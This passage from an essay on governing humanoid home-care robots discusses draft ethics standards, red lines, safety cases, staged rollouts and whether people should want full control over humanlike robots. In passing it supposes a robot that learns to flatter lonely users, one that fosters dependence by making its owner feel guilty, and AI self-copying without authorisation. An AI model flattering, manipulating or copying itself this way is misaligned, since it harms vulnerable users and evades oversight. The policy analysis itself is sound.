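| Switch for the emotional mode | Press it and check what stops | Which behaviour belongs to that mode |
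| Data erasure | Try to recover data from a scrapped robot | How much effort the inspector should make |
| Unalterable identifier | Try to change it | Which attacks it must withstand |
| No excessive companionship | None on the machine alone | How much is too much, and for whom |
| No inducement to dependence | None on the machine alone | How to tell dependence from affection |

Small differences in wording matter even for the easier items. Zhou and Zhang describe continuous identification, whereas Eastern Eye describes a notice at start-up and periodic reminders. An earlier Chinese proposal for human-like AI was more exact, requiring a notice at login and another every two hours, according to Scientific American's *China’s Plans for Humanlike AI Could Set the Tone*. An inspector could check compliance by timing the notices, but a woman with dementia might hear each one and still believe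 that the robot was her sister.

The item on intimate contact would affect the home-care robot most, because the robot washes and lifts the woman every day. If the standard counted every wash as intimate, she would have to confirm each one, but if it covered only sexual contact, the robot could wash her against her will without violating the standard.

Emotional dependence can't be tested on the machine alone because it develops in a person over months. Two people could own identical robots, and only one might stop seeing her friends. Drafters could use a substitute, such as a two-hour daily limit on conversation, but a robot could stay within it and still spend those hours making its owner feel guilty about going out.

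Inspectors with access to the developer's training records could instead check whether the robot's reward included time spent talking. Separate guidelines from China's science ministry discourage designing robots to maximise the time people spend with them. The check would catch a company that pursued dependence deliberately, but might miss one whose robot learned from users' ratings that lonely people give high marks to flattery.

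### Red lines and European rules

The World Economic Forum's *AI red lines*, by members of its council on AI, separates limits on what people may do with AI from limits on what an AI system may do, regardless of who asks. The European Union's AI Act sets limits of the first kind, such as restrictions on using AI for video surveillance. An example of the second is a ban on an AI agent spying through webcams, even if this would help it carry out a legitimate request.

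Governments usually enforce a limit on how people use a system by punishing them after they break it. For a limit on the system's own behaviour, they can also require a licence or certificate before anyone sells it. The EU's Machinery Regulation, adopted in 2023, works mainly in this second way. Under its text, it applies from 20 January 2027. It requires an outside body to assess safety components whose behaviour evolves through machine learning. This could matter for a robot that relies on a learned model to detect people and stop, but it would not settle what the robot may discuss, such as whether it may talk to a woman's nephew about her will.

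The council members want a red line to be clear, to forbid something obviously unacceptable, and to apply everywhere. Their nine examples include a system copying itself without authorisation, breaking into computers, attacking people and pretending to be human. They admit that some of the nine don't meet these criteria, because countries define defamation and discrimination differently and it is hard to say what counts as useful advice on building a weapon.

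China's identification rule does well on all three criteria and closely matches the ban on pretending to be human. The ban on inducing dependence does badly because it is unclear and people disagree about when attachment to a machine becomes harmful. A red line may therefore work well to stop a robot from hitting the woman but poorly to stop it from slowly replacing her friends. If regulators forbade only what they could define precisely, they would leave developers to decide how to handle some of the more likely harms.

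### Safety cases

A safety case can address limits that a single test can't check. The World Economic Forum quotes a UK Ministry of Defence definition of it as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use in a particular environment. OpenAI called for safety cases in September 2026. Developers keep much of the initiative under this approach because they have to make the argument and can choose how to support it.

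For lifting, the company might claim that its robot will not injure the woman or lift her without consent. It could support this with the certificate for the force limiter, a test of the wheelchair's brakes, and 1,000 trial lifts, each with a valid yes. A reviewer could ask who took part in the trials. If they were all healthy volunteers with clear voices, the trials would provide little evidence about lifting a woman whose speech is slurred after a stroke.

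This is more useful than a simple pass because the reviewer can see which assumption has failed. It also ties approval to one version of the robot and one kind of home, so an update or a move to a flat with stairs should reopen the case. But the company chooses the evidence and understands the robot better than anyone who reviews it. If the robot's planner is more capable than the reviewer, she may not be able to tell a sound argument about its plans from a merely persuasive one. She would need access to the robot, money for her own tests and the power to refuse approval.

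### The Collingridge dilemma

Timing matters for any of these arrangements. In 1980, David Collingridge described a dilemma in controlling technology. While a technology is new, people can change it easily but don't know what it will do. By the time its effects are clear, factories, habits and investments depend on it, and changing it is slow and expensive.

Humanoid robots are moving from the first stage towards the second. China produced more than 40,000 in the first half of 2026, and an official expected more than 100,000 for the whole year, according to Global Times (2026). Even if output stayed at 100,000 a year, makers would build another 150,000 during the 18 months allowed for drafting the ethics standard. Some will work in factories, but the rest could be in people's homes before that standard exists. The international safety standard for balancing robots at work, ISO 25785-1, is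 also not due until about 2028.

A company can change how a robot talks by sending out an update, but a secure identifier may need its own chip, which an update can't add to a robot already in someone's home. This is an argument for settling the hardware requirements first, even while people still disagree about companionship.

Standards can also stay in place for a long time. MIIT's 2025 plan includes revising an electrical earthing standard from 2008. A 17-year gap may be acceptable for earthing, but Google replaced its robot planner within four months in 2026. A standard for such a robot would need a short review period, and the woman or her nurse should be able to trigger a review by reporting a problem.

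### Rules for how a system may change

AI makes Collingridge's dilemma worse because a system can keep changing after it is sold. Van de Poel (2023), in *AI, Control and Unintended Consequences*, distinguishes three reasons for unintended effects. Developers may have been careless, they may have lacked knowledge they could not reasonably have had, or the outcome may have depended on events that had not happened yet. For example, what the home-care robot learns next year may depend on whether the nephew moves in. Designing for human values, the method van de Poel helped develop, mainly reduces carelessness. He considers it necessary but not sufficient.

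Some researchers would give the machine moral reasoning so that it could keep its own development within bounds. Similarly, Kamishima, Gremmen and Akizawa suggested training a robot's ethical skills first. Van de Poel rejects this for two reasons. People don't fully understand their own moral abilities, so they are far from able to build them into a machine. Even if they could, the system would be more complicated, and complicated systems whose parts depend closely on one another tend to behave in more unexpected ways.

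His first reason looks somewhat weaker now that language models agree with people on most test questions about household hazards, though agreement is not the same as understanding why the hazards matter. His second reason also applies to safety filters, since they add complexity. But engineers can check a small filter separately from the planner, which they probably couldn't do with a general capacity for moral judgement.

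Van de Poel instead proposes "meta-values", which limit how a system may change. They include reversibility, transparency, accountability and adaptability. Developers would build them in as constraints that the system could not unlearn. For example, a robot might save earlier versions of itself so that its makers could go back to one. If it started serving the woman less food after an update in March, the company could find out what had changed and restore the February version.

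Van de Poel leaves harm and fairness out of his meta-values because what counts as harmful or fair depends more on context and may change over time. This makes his list more stable than a list of forbidden acts, but people can't use it to decide when to reverse a change. Somebody still has to notice that smaller meals are a problem, which is hard if the robot knows more about a patient's digestion than her doctor does. Van de Poel doesn't consider AI that surpasses people and takes over a realistic worry for the foreseeable future, so his proposal mostly assumes that people can recognise a bad change.

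Van de Poel also wants designers to leave people room to intervene and to use a system in ways its makers didn't plan. The woman could then adapt the robot to her own priorities, though her nephew could also adapt it for worse reasons. Van de Poel accepts that such freedom sometimes makes misuse more likely, and he wants designers to decide case by case whether to allow it. For instance, he would keep the chainsaw switch that forces people to hold the saw with both hands.

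### Experiments and irreversible harm

Since nobody can foresee every effect of AI, van de Poel recommends treating its introduction as an experiment on society, with rules and institutions to keep the experiment responsible. People would ask whether experimenting with a technology is acceptable, rather than whether the technology itself is. He expects the system's development to be reversible, but not every consequence. For example, restoring the February version of the robot would not undo a woman's death from the wrong tablet.

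Suppose an update makes the home-care robot cause a serious injury once in every 1,000 days of use. If the company sends the update to 10,000 homes at once and takes five days to notice the problem, it should expect about 50 injuries. Starting with 100 homes would reduce the expected number to about 0.5 over the same period.

| Trial in 100 homes | Robot-days | Expected injuries | Chance of seeing at least one |
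|---|---|---|---|
| 5 days | 500 | 0.5 | 39% |
| 30 days | 3,000 | 3 | 95% |

Starting small prevents most of the harm, but a short trial will probably miss the fault, and one long enough to find it reliably will probably injure about three people. This kind of experiment detects a danger by letting it happen, so restoring the old software can only prevent further injuries.

Experiments therefore suit harms that people can undo or tolerate, such as an irritating voice or a badly stacked cupboard. For potentially fatal mistakes, the company needs to set limits before the trial begins. A dispenser could physically hold back any dose above the daily maximum, and a nurse could approve each change to the medicine during the trial. To set these limits, the company must also foresee the kind of harm, but not every way the robot could cause it.

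Some losses fall between these cases. If the woman has talked to the robot every evening for two years, restoring an old version might take away the companion she knows. Her grief might be permanent although the software change would be fully reversible. Van de Poel's method works best if regulators deal with such attachment early, even though they will know least about it then.

### Whether people should want full control

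All these proposals assume that people ought to control robots as fully as they can. Nyholm (2022), in *A new control problem?*, disputes this for robots that look and behave like people. Complete control over another person is wrong in itself, even when it makes everyone safer. Nyholm argues that a very humanlike robot represents a person, so wanting complete control over it represents something wrong. He doubts that robots will ever have minds like ours, but his objection doesn't require them to have minds at all. Yet giving up control could be dangerous, and he calls this conflict a control dilemma.

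His preferred solution is to avoid building humanlike robots without a strong reason. If they are built anyway, people could at least show that they would find such control over a human being wrong. The advice is easy to follow in home care, because a robot with wheels and no face can still lift the woman and open doors, which is what she needs.

A permissible action range is much less than full control. Human carers also work under limits. They may not wash a competent adult who refuses, or give one person's tablets to another, and nobody thinks these rules make them slaves. The comparison is imperfect because a carer can resign and has some say in the law, but it shows that limits are not objectionable in themselves. Full control might also be unsafe. Nyholm cites an example from Yampolskiy in which a self-driving car obeys a passenger's order to stop in the middle of a motorway. A care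 robot that obeyed an order to stop immediately while lifting someone would be just as dangerous.

Nyholm himself supplies another reply. He thinks that an AI system pursuing a person's own goals can be an extension of that person, and that controlling it is then a form of self-control, which many philosophers value for its own sake. On this view, the moral worth of control depends heavily on who has it. If the woman uses the robot to get up when she likes and invite whom she likes, she regains some control over her environment, which is on Nussbaum's list. But if her nephew or the manufacturer controls the robot, it can become a means of controlling her.

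This reply would be weaker if robots came to have minds like ours, because the woman could hardly treat another person as an extension of herself. People might then owe the robot a say in its work and the right to refuse some tasks, but it still wouldn't be allowed to wash her without her consent.
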